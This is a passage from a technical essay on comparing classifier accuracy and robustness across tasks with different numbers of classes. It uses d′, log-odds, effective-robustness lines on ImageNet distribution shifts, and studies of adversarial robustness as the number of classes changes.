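Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2016) prove in *How many faces can be recognized?* that any distribution of U is possible for some classifier and some population of classes. They also prove that if a classifier knows the exact distribution of the data in every class and uses it optimally, higher values of U are at least as common as lower ones. For such a classifier, the first row of the table is impossible, but 90% accuracy with two classes is still compatible with anything from about 45% (if U is spread evenly between 0.8 and 1) to 82% (the know-or-guess model) with ten. Converting accuracy from one number of classes to another therefore requires an assumption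 about U, and converting to d′ assumes normally distributed evidence.

A researcher who has the classifier's scores can avoid assuming that d′ stays constant by shortening the longer list of classes. Suppose the true class outscores r of the K − 1 wrong classes in a K-class test. In a random shorter list of M classes that includes the true class, the classifier is right if the other M − 1 classes all come from those r. The probability of this is C(r, M−1)/C(K−1, M−1), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For example, an item whose true class ranks second out of 100 would be classified correctly in 91% of random lists of ten. Averaging this probability over items gives the expected accuracy on ten classes without retraining the classifier.

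Predicting accuracy for a longer list of classes is harder, because that accuracy depends on differences between items that can't be seen with a short list. With a thousand classes, the model classifies an item correctly 37% of the time if the true class beats 99.9% of all possible rivals, and 90% of the time if it beats 99.99%. With ten classes, the model is correct more than 99% of the time in both cases.

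### How well predictions for more classes have worked

Some published predictions involve far more options than researchers could test. Kay and colleagues (2008) built a program that used a scan of a person's visual cortex to identify which photograph they were looking at. As Zheng and colleagues recount, it was right more than 75% of the time with 1,750 photographs, and Kay's group estimated that accuracy would fall below 10% only with about three billion. An accuracy of 75% with 1,750 options is a d′ of 4.1. If d′ stayed constant, accuracy would fall below 10% at about twenty million photographs.

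Zheng and colleagues compared two ways of estimating U over smaller ranges. Their own method fits a flexible curve to a classifier's average accuracy on lists of every length up to the one tested, then extends the curve to longer lists. The other method, adapted from Kay's group, smooths the scores of the wrong classes for each item, estimates U from the smoothed scores, and raises that estimate to the power M − 1.

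One test used images of printed characters in Telugu, an Indian script. The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on 100 characters and predicted accuracy on 400. Because the results include the true accuracy on both lists, we can also calculate what a constant d′ would have predicted:

| Classifier | True accuracy, 100 classes | True accuracy, 400 classes | Constant d′ | Curve fitting | Smoothing |
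|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.1% | 98.6% | 97.6% | 98.4% | 89.1% |
| Logistic regression | 84.9% | 71.1% | 73% | 72.1% | 70.9% |
| Support vector machine | 75.8% | 54.5% | 61% | 59.7% | 43.7% |

Assuming a constant d′ works almost as well as curve fitting here, although it uses only one accuracy figure. As the list grows from 100 to 400 characters, the measured d′ rises from 5.1 to 5.3 for the network, falls very slightly from 3.6 for logistic regression, and falls from 3.3 to 3.1 for the support vector machine. None of the three classifiers scores its classes separately, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. The evidence is also limited to one script, one random choice of 100 characters, and a fourfold increase in list size. With a starting list of 20 characters instead, curve fitting predicted 88% accuracy on 400 for logistic regression, which was 17 points too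 high.

The face test meets the second assumption. The program had one reference photograph for each of 1,672 people and matched each new picture to the person whose photograph was closest. Predictions of accuracy on all 1,672 people from random groups of 100 were typically off by 11 points with curve fitting and 5 points with the better version of smoothing. Starting from 400 people cut the errors to 5 and 2.4 points. Smoothing was much worse on the Telugu network, perhaps because small errors in U grow quickly when U is raised to a high power. With 400 classes, an item with a U of 0.999 is classified correctly 67% of the time, but one with a U of 0.998 only 45%.

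Slavutsky and Benjamini (2020), in *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes*, combined the two kinds of information. They trained a small neural network to estimate U for each item from its scores, adjusting the estimates to reproduce the accuracies observed on shorter lists. They tested the method on three extrapolations: from 10 to 100 classes of CIFAR-100 images, from 200 to 1,672 faces, and from 200 to 1,000 photographs identified from brain scans. Its errors were 18%, 32% and 22% smaller than those of curve fitting. Smoothing was still the best method for faces, by 38%.

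Much of the remaining error came from the initial choice of classes, which no method can correct if the first ten are unusually easy. Slavutsky and Benjamini also point out that a model that can adapt its internal features to new classes should do better than they predict. This matters when we compare d′ between separately trained classifiers. A network trained on a hundred classes may have learned finer features than one trained on ten, and its higher d′ would then reflect a real difference between the models.

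### Language models

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, converted multiple-choice scores to d′ and compared them with a measure that involves no list of options. Three small language models answered 2,000 trivia questions with four options each:

| Model | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 97.5% | 3.31 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 94.5% | 2.85 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 80.4% | 1.91 |

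The models also answered trivia questions in their own words. Cacioli took the average log-probability of each answer's text as the model's confidence, and calculated dₐ from how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. It was lower than the multiple-choice d′ by 1.9 units on average. The order changed too. At one standard setting, dₐ was 1.39 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 1.97 for Mistral, although Llama did better on multiple choice. (The figure for Mistral depends on how the confidence scores are grouped, and 1.5 may be closer.)

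Cacioli had hoped the two measures would at least agree on which subjects a model knows best. The correlations across five subject areas were positive, between 0.46 and 0.84, but none was statistically significant. Part of the problem is a ceiling effect, because d′ rises steeply near a perfect score. If a subject had 400 questions, a model with a d′ of 3.3 would get about ten wrong, give or take three. Seven mistakes would give a d′ of 3.5 and thirteen would give 3.2, so luck could hide real differences between subjects.

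The gap of 1.9 units is too large for the ceiling to explain, but it doesn't show that d′ depends on the number of options, because the two measures describe different comparisons. A wrong answer that a model writes freely is likely under that model, so it is harder to tell from the right answer than a wrong option supplied in a list. The automatic marking also lowered dₐ by counting many right answers as wrong.

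Lee and Son's experiment comes closer to the vocabulary studies, because the extra options were all drawn from the same stock of correct Korean sentences. Converting their corrected scores back to accuracy shows what a constant d′ predicts for a hundred options:

| Model | 4 options | 100 options | Constant d′ predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 86% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 71% | 74% |
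| A.X-4.0 | 89% | 56% | 45% |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 93% | 21% | 56% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 81% | 14% | 31% |

For the two Gemini models, the prediction is within three points when the number of options increases 25-fold. The ceiling effect makes the predictions uncertain by a few points. The last two models do far worse than predicted. For HyperCLOVAX-Think, this is partly because of its bias towards the top of long lists.

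A.X-4.0 does better than predicted, possibly because the questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a d′ of 3 on half the questions and 0 on the other half. Its accuracy is 60% with four options and 21% with a thousand. Those accuracies convert to overall d′ values of 1.2 and 2.4, even though d′ on each question stays the same. With a thousand options, the model still gets many of the easy questions right but almost none of the hard ones, so the overall d′ moves closer to that of the easy questions.

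For the pooled lists of Eltahir and colleagues, which combine the options of several questions, a constant d′ overestimates the damage. These are some results for QuALITY, their reading-comprehension test:

| Model | 4 options | 20 options | Constant d′ predicts | Know-or-guess predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 84% | 94% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.3% | 74.6% | 63% | 83% |
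| Qwen3-32B | 82.7% | 69.0% | 57% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 39% | 63% |

All eleven text models have accuracies between those predicted by a constant d′ and by the know-or-guess model. The change of format doesn't explain this, since the same happens when a pooled list grows. Pooling six questions instead of three doubled the list from 12 to 24 options, and Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 70% to 64%. A constant d′ predicts 59%, and the know-or-guess model predicts 69%.

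Unequal difficulty may again explain part of this. Another reason is that an option written for one question is often a poor answer to another. If Qwen2.5-7B has a d′ of 1.5, we would expect its 46.7% score with about 12 equally strong wrong options, but the list contains 19. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the equivalent number of wrong options is about 6.

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, adding options barely lowered some models' accuracy. Gemma 3 12B got 31.1% with four options and 29.9% with twenty. For twenty options, a constant d′ predicts about 7% and the know-or-guess model predicts 13%. Gemma could probably pick out the few options that belonged to each question, even when it couldn't pick out the right one.

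### Classes that come in groups

Image classes raise the same difficulty. A classifier mainly confuses a beagle with other breeds of dog, so adding "teapot" or "suspension bridge" to the list makes a picture of a beagle no harder to classify. Zheng and colleagues name this as a limitation of their theorem, because researchers often build a class list by dividing a subject into ever finer categories rather than drawing classes at random.

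Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time with 1,000 classes. If it is equally likely to confuse the true class with any of the other 999, its d′ is 4.1. But if the classes form 200 groups of five, and the classifier confuses classes only within a group, each picture is in effect a five-option question, and 80% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of only 2.1. Using the formula with 1,000 options would therefore make this classifier look about twice as sensitive as one that is 80% accurate on five unrelated classes, even though both separate the true class equally well from the classes they might confuse it with.

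Groups affect the share of d′ that a model keeps much more than they affect the loss. Green and Dai's approximation can be rearranged to d′ ≈ m + s·z(P), where P is accuracy, and m and s depend only on the number of competing classes. When we subtract robust d′ from clean d′, m cancels. What remains is s times the change in z(P), and s only varies from 1.41 with two competing classes to 1.06 with a thousand. The ratio has no such protection, because m ranges from 0 to 3.24. This is what happens to the ten-class model of the running example, whose accuracy falls from 95% to 55%:

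| Classes that compete, including the true one | Clean d′ | Robust d′ | Loss | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 0.18 | 2.15 | 8% |
| 4 | 2.92 | 0.99 | 1.92 | 34% |
| 10 | 3.42 | 1.62 | 1.80 | 47% |

The two-class model's d′ falls by 1.58, to 32% of its original value. The ten-class model therefore loses more d′ however many of its classes compete, but it keeps a larger share only if at least four do. Unlike the loss, the share is the same under both conventions for two-class tasks, so neither measure is reliable in every respect.

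CIFAR-100 consists of twenty groups of five related classes. If the hundred-class models in Bunzel's averages were effectively choosing only among the five classes in a group, they would lose 1.1 units of d′ under attack and keep 29% of their original d′, instead of losing 0.97 and keeping 67%. They would still lose less than the ten-class models, which lose 1.26 and keep 56%, but they would no longer keep a larger share.

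Changing the pictures can also change the number of competing classes. A slightly blurred beagle may be confused only with other dogs, while a heavily blurred one may also be mistaken for a cat or a cushion. Using the same number of competing classes before and after the blur would then misstate both the loss and the share.

Testing on random shorter lists of classes can reveal groups of lookalikes. The classifier with 200 groups of five would have a d′ of 4.9 on random pairs of classes, 4.6 on random lists of a hundred and 4.1 on the full thousand, because a longer list is more likely to include lookalikes. Unequal difficulty makes d′ rise as the list gets longer, so a steady d′ could also mean that the two effects cancel.

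The choice of classes can matter more than their number. The chance rate is 10% for any ten classes, but the same classifier's accuracy would depend on which ten were used. It would be right 99.7% of the time on ten drawn at random, because they would rarely include two members of one group, and 80% of the time on ten that make up two complete groups.

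## Comparing test sets under distribution shift

A distribution shift is a change in where a classifier's inputs come from, for instance from photographs to sketches. Researchers measure its effect by comparing accuracy on a standard test set with accuracy on a second set from the new source. The second set often has a shorter class list too, so the chance rate changes along with the pictures. The usual examples are variants of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes:

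| Test set | Contents | Classes | 1/M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected like the originals | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black and white sketches | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 200 | 0.5% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 network got wrong | 200 | 0.5% |
| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual positions and settings | 113 shared with ImageNet | 0.9% |
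| YTBB-Robust | Video frames | 24 broad classes | 4.2% |

All these chance rates are low, but the number of wrong options still affects accuracy. If a network is right 60% of the time with 1,000 options, a constant d′ implies that it would be right about 76% of the time with a random 200 of them. If the shifted test set had only those 200 options, a shift that lowered accuracy by 16 points would go unnoticed, because the network would still score about 60%.

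### Matching the class lists

The simplest remedy is to use the same classes for both test sets. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. When a shifted test set covered only some of the ImageNet classes, they restricted the standard test set to the same classes. They give the chance rate on ImageNet-A, which has 200 classes, as 0.5%. That figure is correct only if the model must choose among those 200 classes, because random guessing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

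The set of classes a network can choose from may greatly affect the results. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, applied a filter like the one behind ImageNet-A to 10,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs from the same 200 classes. A photograph passed if ResNet-50 got it wrong, with low confidence, in all ten croppings. The filter passed 6.9% of the photographs when the network could choose any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but only 2.3% when it had to choose among the 200.

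Matching equalises the number of options but not their difficulty. Guo reports that 6.5% of the photographs in ImageNet-A's 200 classes are mislabelled, compared with 11.1% across all 1,000 classes, so the 200 classes may be easier for that reason alone.

Two lists with the same number of classes can differ greatly in difficulty, and which one is easier can depend on the model. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) tested a network trained on 15 million captioned web photographs. It was right 74.1% of the time on 100 varied ImageNet classes and 8.6% of the time on 100 dog breeds, though the chance rate is 1% on both. Captions seem to teach a network broad distinctions and little about breeds. VGG-16, an older network trained on ImageNet's own labels, did slightly better on the breeds, with an average accuracy under distribution shift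 of 43.3%, compared with 40.2% on the varied classes.

The images matter as well as the classes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made three new test sets with the same 1,000 classes, all from one pool of photographs. They had asked at least ten people per photograph whether it showed its class, and the three sets differ in how many had to agree:

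| Average share who agreed | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers had checked all three test sets for wrong labels. Accuracy still varied by 14 points across them, although the classes and the chance rate were the same.

Even when each shifted set is matched to its own standard set, the shifted sets can have different classes from one another. For example, *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) uses one list of 100 classes for ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch, and other lists for ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. If a model does worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNetV2, the different classes may explain part of the gap.

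### The same sixteen answers for people and networks

People can't pick one of 1,000 labels in a second or two, and few could tell apart the more than 100 dog breeds in ImageNet. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) therefore gave people and networks the same 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and bottle. A person saw an image for a fifth of a second, then a burst of visual noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. For the networks, the researchers ignored every ImageNet class outside the 16 categories and counted the category of the most probable remaining class as the answer. The chance rate was 6.25% for both people and networks.

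These are the results for grey, low-contrast images without noise and with a moderate amount of random pixel noise:

| | No noise | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

People and GoogLeNet chose from the same number of options and had nearly the same accuracy without noise, so the accuracy drop, the retention ratio, chance-corrected accuracy and d′ all lead to the same conclusion, that people were more robust. The result is of historical interest because the networks date from 2012 to 2014, but the design still works for any model that gives a probability for each class.

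Matched options don't prevent biased answers. With stronger noise, AlexNet called 92% of the images bottles and GoogLeNet 86%, while people kept using all the categories. Counting only the most probable class may also disadvantage some categories. If a network spreads its probability over forty breeds of dog, a single kind of bottle can be more probable than any one breed even when "dog" is far more probable in total. Adding up the probabilities within each category would avoid this.

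### Accuracies on a straight line

When researchers can't match the difficulty of two test sets, they can measure it with a large number of models. Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, and the accuracies lay close to a straight line. For ImageNet it was

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

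The slope was above 1, so more accurate models lost fewer points. The fit was even better on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy P with z(P), the inverse cumulative normal function used to calculate d′. On this scale, the relation is z(new) = u·z(old) + v, where u and v are the same for all models.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that would produce such a line, though they stress that it may not be the true explanation. Each classifier has a skill a and each image a difficulty t. The classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(a − t), where Φ is the inverse of z. Suppose that difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. An answer is right when difficulty plus standard normal noise stays below the classifier's skill. The sum of the two has a variance of σ² + 1, so

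accuracy = Φ((a − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), and z(accuracy) = (a − μ)/√(σ² + 1).

This holds for both test sets, with different values of μ and σ. Eliminating the skill a gives a straight line with

u = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1),

where 1 stands for the old set and 2 for the new one. If difficulty varies equally in both sets, u is 1 and every classifier loses the same amount on the probit scale. With a v of −0.4, for example, accuracy falls from 95% to 89%, from 80% to 67% or from 60% to 44%. Unequal drops in accuracy can thus come from the same increase in difficulty.

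The skill model has no chance rate, so it predicts that a classifier with very little skill gets nothing right. This is nearly true with 1,000 classes but badly wrong with two. We can fix this by adding guessing, as in the know-or-guess model. Accuracy then becomes 1/M + (1 − 1/M)Φ((a − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), and the straight line appears only if we correct accuracy for guessing before taking the probit.

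### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues used such lines to separate robustness from accuracy. In their example, one model falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on the shifted one, while another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is better on the shifted set, but it also started higher, and they would call the first one more robust. Their measure, effective robustness, is

ρ = accuracy on the shifted set − β(accuracy on the standard set),

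where β(x) is the accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary model whose standard accuracy is x. They fitted the line to models trained only on ImageNet without any special method for robustness. If we borrow the ImageNet line of Recht and colleagues, it predicts 68.6% for the first model and 79.7% for the second. Their effective robustness is then +6.4 and −3.7 points. (The second figure extends the line a little, because no model behind it was more than 83% accurate.)

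A model with positive effective robustness isn't necessarily useful. Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted test set when a training method is added to a given model. On one set of video frames, networks trained to withstand attacks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. Their average relative robustness was −8.5 points, because the training had greatly lowered their accuracy on ordinary frames.

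The linear trend between accuracy on the original and shifted test sets can break down near the chance rate. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, because it contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore fit two lines that meet at ResNet-50.

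On a two-class task, a constant classifier, which ignores its input, can have high effective robustness. Suppose the line that predicts shifted accuracy from original accuracy has slope u = 1 and intercept v = −0.5 on the probit scale. A constant classifier gets 50% on both test sets, but the line predicts only 31% on the shifted one, so its effective robustness is +19 points. With 1,000 classes and the same line, its effective robustness is less than a tenth of a point.

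Effective robustness also can't be used to tell which of two tasks is harder to protect from distribution shift. It is measured against a line fitted separately for each task, so an ordinary model scores about zero on every task, however much accuracy it loses under the shift. It is undefined for the two models in the running example because there are no other models to fit a line to.

### Probit accuracy and d′

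The probit of accuracy resembles d′ because both use the normal distribution, but it doesn't adjust for the number of classes. A model that guesses at random always has a d′ of 0, while its probit of accuracy is 0 with two classes, −1.28 with ten and −3.09 with 1,000.

In the running example, both models start at a probit of 1.64. The two-class model falls by 1.12 and the ten-class model by 1.52. Multiplying the first fall by √2 and the second by about 1.2 converts them to the d′ losses of 1.58 and 1.80 found earlier. The probit scale therefore exaggerates the gap between the two models' losses, but the ten-class model loses more on both scales.

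### Log-odds and the choice model

Log-odds offer a way to take account of M without tables or numerical searches. They follow from a model of choice named after the psychologist Duncan Luce. Each option has a positive weight, and the chance of picking it is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If every wrong class has a weight of 1 and the true class has a weight of eˢ, accuracy is

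P = eˢ/(eˢ + M − 1).

The odds of being right, P/(1 − P), are then eˢ/(M − 1). Taking logarithms gives

s = logit(P) + ln(M − 1),

where logit(P) is the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). The quantity s measures the strength of the evidence for the true class. It is 0 for a model that guesses, whatever the number of classes.

The term ln(M − 1) depends only on the task, so it cancels when we subtract robust s from clean s. If the choice model holds, the fall in plain log-odds is already comparable between tasks with different numbers of classes:

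| Task | Clean log-odds | Robust log-odds | Fall | Clean s | Robust s | Share of s kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 2.94 | 0.85 | 2.10 | 2.94 | 0.85 | 29% |
| Ten classes | 2.94 | 0.20 | 2.74 | 5.14 | 2.40 | 47% |

The change to the inputs divided the two-class model's odds of being right by 8 and the ten-class model's by 16. As with d′, the ten-class model loses more but keeps a larger share of what it started with.

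Because ln(M − 1) cancels, the fall in log-odds doesn't depend on the chance rate, and neither does the accuracy drop. The two measures therefore always rank models with the same clean accuracy in the same order. However, falling to chance would have lowered the ten-class model's log-odds by 5.14, compared with 2.94 for the two-class model. Only the share of s kept accounts for this difference, and calculating it requires the ln(M − 1) term.

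The choice model differs from the d′ model only in assuming that the noise follows a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one, which yields Luce's formula. A Gumbel distribution is skewed and produces unusually high values more often. This makes a wrong class more likely to score highest by chance, so adding classes lowers accuracy more. If the two-class model of the running example had ten options, the shift would reduce its accuracy from 68% to 21% under the choice model and from 77% to 26% under the d′ model.

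The experiments with longer lists mostly favour a constant d′ over the choice model. Under the choice model, going from 100 to 400 options divides the odds of a correct answer by 399/99, or about four. For the logistic regression that classified Telugu characters, this predicts a fall from 84.9% to 58%. Its actual accuracy was 71%, and a constant d′ predicted 73%. In Lee and Son's test, Gemini 3 Pro scored 86% with 100 sentences, compared with predictions of 67% from the choice model and 84% from a constant d′. The choice model was closer for the two weakest language models, but one of those had a strong bias towards the top of the list.

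If the noise is normal, drops in log-odds aren't quite comparable either. At a starting accuracy of 95%, a d′ loss of 1.80 lowers the log-odds by 2.74 with ten classes but only by 2.35 with two. More than half of the gap between 2.10 and 2.74 would therefore come from the log-odds scale. Log-odds are still a reasonable quick check, because this error is small compared with the distortion in raw accuracy.

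Recht and colleagues' results show how much the scale can matter with real models. They note that accuracy fell further on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. These are the most accurate models on each original test set:

| | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the old set | 98.4% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy on the new set | 95.5% | 72.2% |
| Accuracy drop | 2.9 points | 10.7 points |
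| Share of chance-corrected accuracy kept | 97% | 87% |
| Fall in log-odds | 1.06 | 0.62 |
| Loss of d′ | about 0.5 | about 0.4 |

The CIFAR-10 model held up much better than the ImageNet model by accuracy, with or without correction for guessing. It lost more by log-odds and d′, because its errors almost tripled while those of the ImageNet model rose by about 60%. The difference in log-odds is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. But these figures reflect the two shifts as much as the two models, and the increase in difficulty from the old images to the new ones may have been larger for CIFAR-10.

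### Whether the lines still hold

Taori and colleagues fitted their lines to log-odds rather than probits because log-odds gave the best fit. The two scales are nearly proportional over most of the range, so a good fit on either is weak evidence for which noise model is right. Neither they nor Recht and colleagues included a term for the number of classes. Leaving it out doesn't affect the log-odds fit, because adding ln(M − 1) to every model's score shifts all the points by the same amount.

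CLIP was the first major exception to the linear trend between accuracy on original and shifted test sets. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose about 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes, partly by training networks on the same images with and without captions. It concluded that the variety of CLIP's training images explains nearly all of its robustness, and that learning from language adds little.

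Not every network that has seen more data has this advantage. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) fitted a probit line to 78 networks trained only on ImageNet and compared it with 55 networks pre-trained on other data before training on ImageNet. Some of the 55 were far above the line on ImageNet-Sketch, but on ImageNetV2 none exceeded it by more than 1.8 points. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that pre-training helps with unfamiliar kinds of input, such as sketches, but not with biases in the final training data. Final training on ImageNet also tends to reduce effective robustness, and the CLIP models that did so well on ImageNetV2 had not been through it.

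Feuer and colleagues compared more than 650 models and found that the linear trend no longer held for all shifts and all models, even among networks with the same training data. They instead used average accuracy over four shifted test sets. Averaging brings back the problem of unequal class lists, because ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R share only 35 of the 100 classes used in the experiments.

More recent work also finds exceptions, though some of the evidence is limited. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies shifts in which label frequencies change within each data source. It measures each model's accuracy on the group of items it classifies worst, and finds no strong correlation between this accuracy on the standard and shifted test sets. But the result comes from five training runs with different random seeds, and such runs may be too similar to show a linear relationship.

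*ODP-Bench* (2025), which tests methods for predicting accuracy on shifted data, shows that a few outliers with low accuracy can produce a high R², the usual measure of linear fit, even when there is no real linear relation. Models that have learned almost nothing could have the same effect on a plot of standard against shifted accuracy, because their accuracy is near the chance rate on both axes.

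Some of this work deals with the chance rate indirectly. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which looks for linear trends in results on tabular data and numerical representations of text, plots macro F1 as well as accuracy because shifts often come with unequal class frequencies. F1 combines the share of a class's items that a model finds with the share of its answers for that class that are right, and macro F1 is the average over classes. Macro F1 helps with class imbalance, but its chance level still depends on the number of classes. When classes are equally frequent, a model that always gives the same answer has a macro F1 of 33% with two classes and less than 2% with ten.

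Other analyses need no correction for guessing. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) evaluates language models with a method close to effective robustness. It subtracts the score predicted by in-domain performance from each out-of-domain score, then measures how strongly the residuals correlate between test sets. If the prediction is linear, correcting every accuracy for guessing would not change these correlations, because the correction only shifts and rescales the accuracies on each test set.

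On benchmarks with many classes, wrong labels can distort effective robustness more than guessing does. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that CLIP failed to classify correctly in any of 324 croppings. Using the original labels, Guo found that 22 models trained on images and text had an average effective robustness of −3.7 points on it. Correcting the labels raised the average to +2.1, so the models went from less robust than expected to more robust. Many of those corrections came from two AI judges. On the half of the benchmark where people had checked the labels, effective robustness rose from −12.5 to −8.4 but stayed negative.

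## Whether classifiers with more classes are easier to attack

Several studies report that classifiers are easier to attack when they have more classes. Part of this effect arises because robust accuracy falls as classes are added, even if d′ stays the same. In the running example, the two-class model's robust accuracy of 70% would fall to 47% with four classes, 37% with six and 26% with ten. The extra classes count as a weakness only if robust accuracy falls faster than this.

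### Three experiments with two to ten classes

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, trained networks on classes 0 to n of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), raising n step by step. They attacked each network with the fast gradient sign method, a variant that begins with a random step, projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that works. Of the images each network classified correctly before an attack, they measured the share it still got right afterward. This share fell on all three datasets as n rose, though not smoothly.

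In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) found that robustness fell as the number of classes grew, though they tested only MNIST and the fast gradient sign method. They trained nine networks, the first on the digits 0 and 1 and the last on all ten. They chose MNIST because networks are about equally accurate on any subset of its digits, so clean accuracy could hardly explain differences under attack. Robustness fell both when they used all available training images and when they used 10,000 images in total, divided evenly among the classes.

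Neither team corrected for chance. Sun and colleagues looked only at images that were classified correctly before the attack, which removes differences in clean accuracy but not lucky guesses. Their training set also grew with n, and another experiment in the same paper shows that more training data first lowers this score and then raises it. Fixing the total at 10,000 images has a drawback too, because each digit then gets 5,000 training images in the two-digit task and 1,000 in the ten-digit task. But robustness also fell when every digit kept all its images, so training data can't easily explain the whole trend. The order in which the digits were added might explain some of it, because 0 and 1 look very different, while 9, which was added last, resembles both 4 and 7.

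Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, avoided most of these problems by testing every model on the same task, telling one CIFAR-10 class, say dogs, from everything else. The simplest model learned two labels, "dog" and "other". The next learned "dog", "cat" and "other", and so on up to all ten classes. An attack succeeded only if it made the model classify a dog as something else or something else as a dog. The chance rate was therefore the same for every model and needed no correction. All the models used the same photographs, and the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random orders of the classes.

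Robust accuracy still fell as the number of labels grew. Merging ten labels into six changed little, but merging them into four or two made the models much more robust. This is the best evidence of the three that extra classes reduce robustness, because the scale can't have caused the drop. But the drop comes from the labels used in training. Qian and colleagues used adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. With ten labels, part of that training may go towards defending boundaries that don't matter for the test, such as the one between cats and aeroplanes.

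They used the finding to build a ten-class classifier out of ten two-class networks, each trained to recognise one class. The classifier chooses the class whose network gives the highest score. Under PGD attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation, robust accuracy rose from 61.5% to 63.5% for ResNet-18 and from 47.4% to 55.4% for a smaller network. Both the old and the new classifiers choose among ten classes, so we can compare these accuracies directly.

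### Labels in training and options in the test

With ordinary training, extra labels can make a network more robust. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compares networks trained on all ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 with networks trained on only two labels, which were odd or even digits for MNIST and the first or last five classes for CIFAR-10. Both kinds of network were tested on the two-label task, and the ten-label networks were more accurate under PGD attacks.

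The researchers prove a similar result for a small two-layer network and data that form k separate clusters, about half of them in each class. If the network learns only two labels, each neuron learns to respond to the average of all the clusters in one class. An attacker can then fool the network by moving an image against that average, over a distance of the order of √(d/k), where d is the number of input dimensions. If the network learns a label for each cluster, its neurons respond to single clusters and it withstands changes of the order of √d, which is about three times as far for ten clusters, ignoring constants. Finer labels don't guarantee this robustness, because the researchers also construct a network that tells all k clusters apart and is still fragile.

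This doesn't contradict Qian and colleagues, whose experiment on the number of labels measured robustness only after adversarial training. With ordinary training they measured only clean accuracy, which improved slightly with extra labels.

Research on distribution shift also suggests that networks are more robust with more labels in training and fewer options in the test. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) found that networks were most robust after pre-training on all 1,000 ImageNet labels, and only slightly less so after pre-training on 232 broader ones. Feuer and colleagues found that trained networks became more accurate and more robust when they had fewer classes to choose from in the test.

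### A limit that holds for any classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved an upper limit on robustness that falls as the number of classes K rises. The version for K equal classes makes three assumptions:

- A generator produces every image from a list of random numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution.
- The generator is smooth, so a small change to the numbers makes only a small change to the image.
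- The classifier gives each of its K answers equally often.

Suppose the attacker may move the list of numbers by a distance t. The share of images whose answer the attacker can't change is then at most

K × [1 − Φ(z(1 − 1/K) + t)].

Working this out for several numbers of classes gives these upper limits:

| Classes | Answers that survive t = 0.5 | Answers that survive t = 1 | Median distance to another answer |
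|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 32% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 37% | 11% | 0.36 |
| 100 | 24% | 4% | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 17% | 2% | 0.20 |

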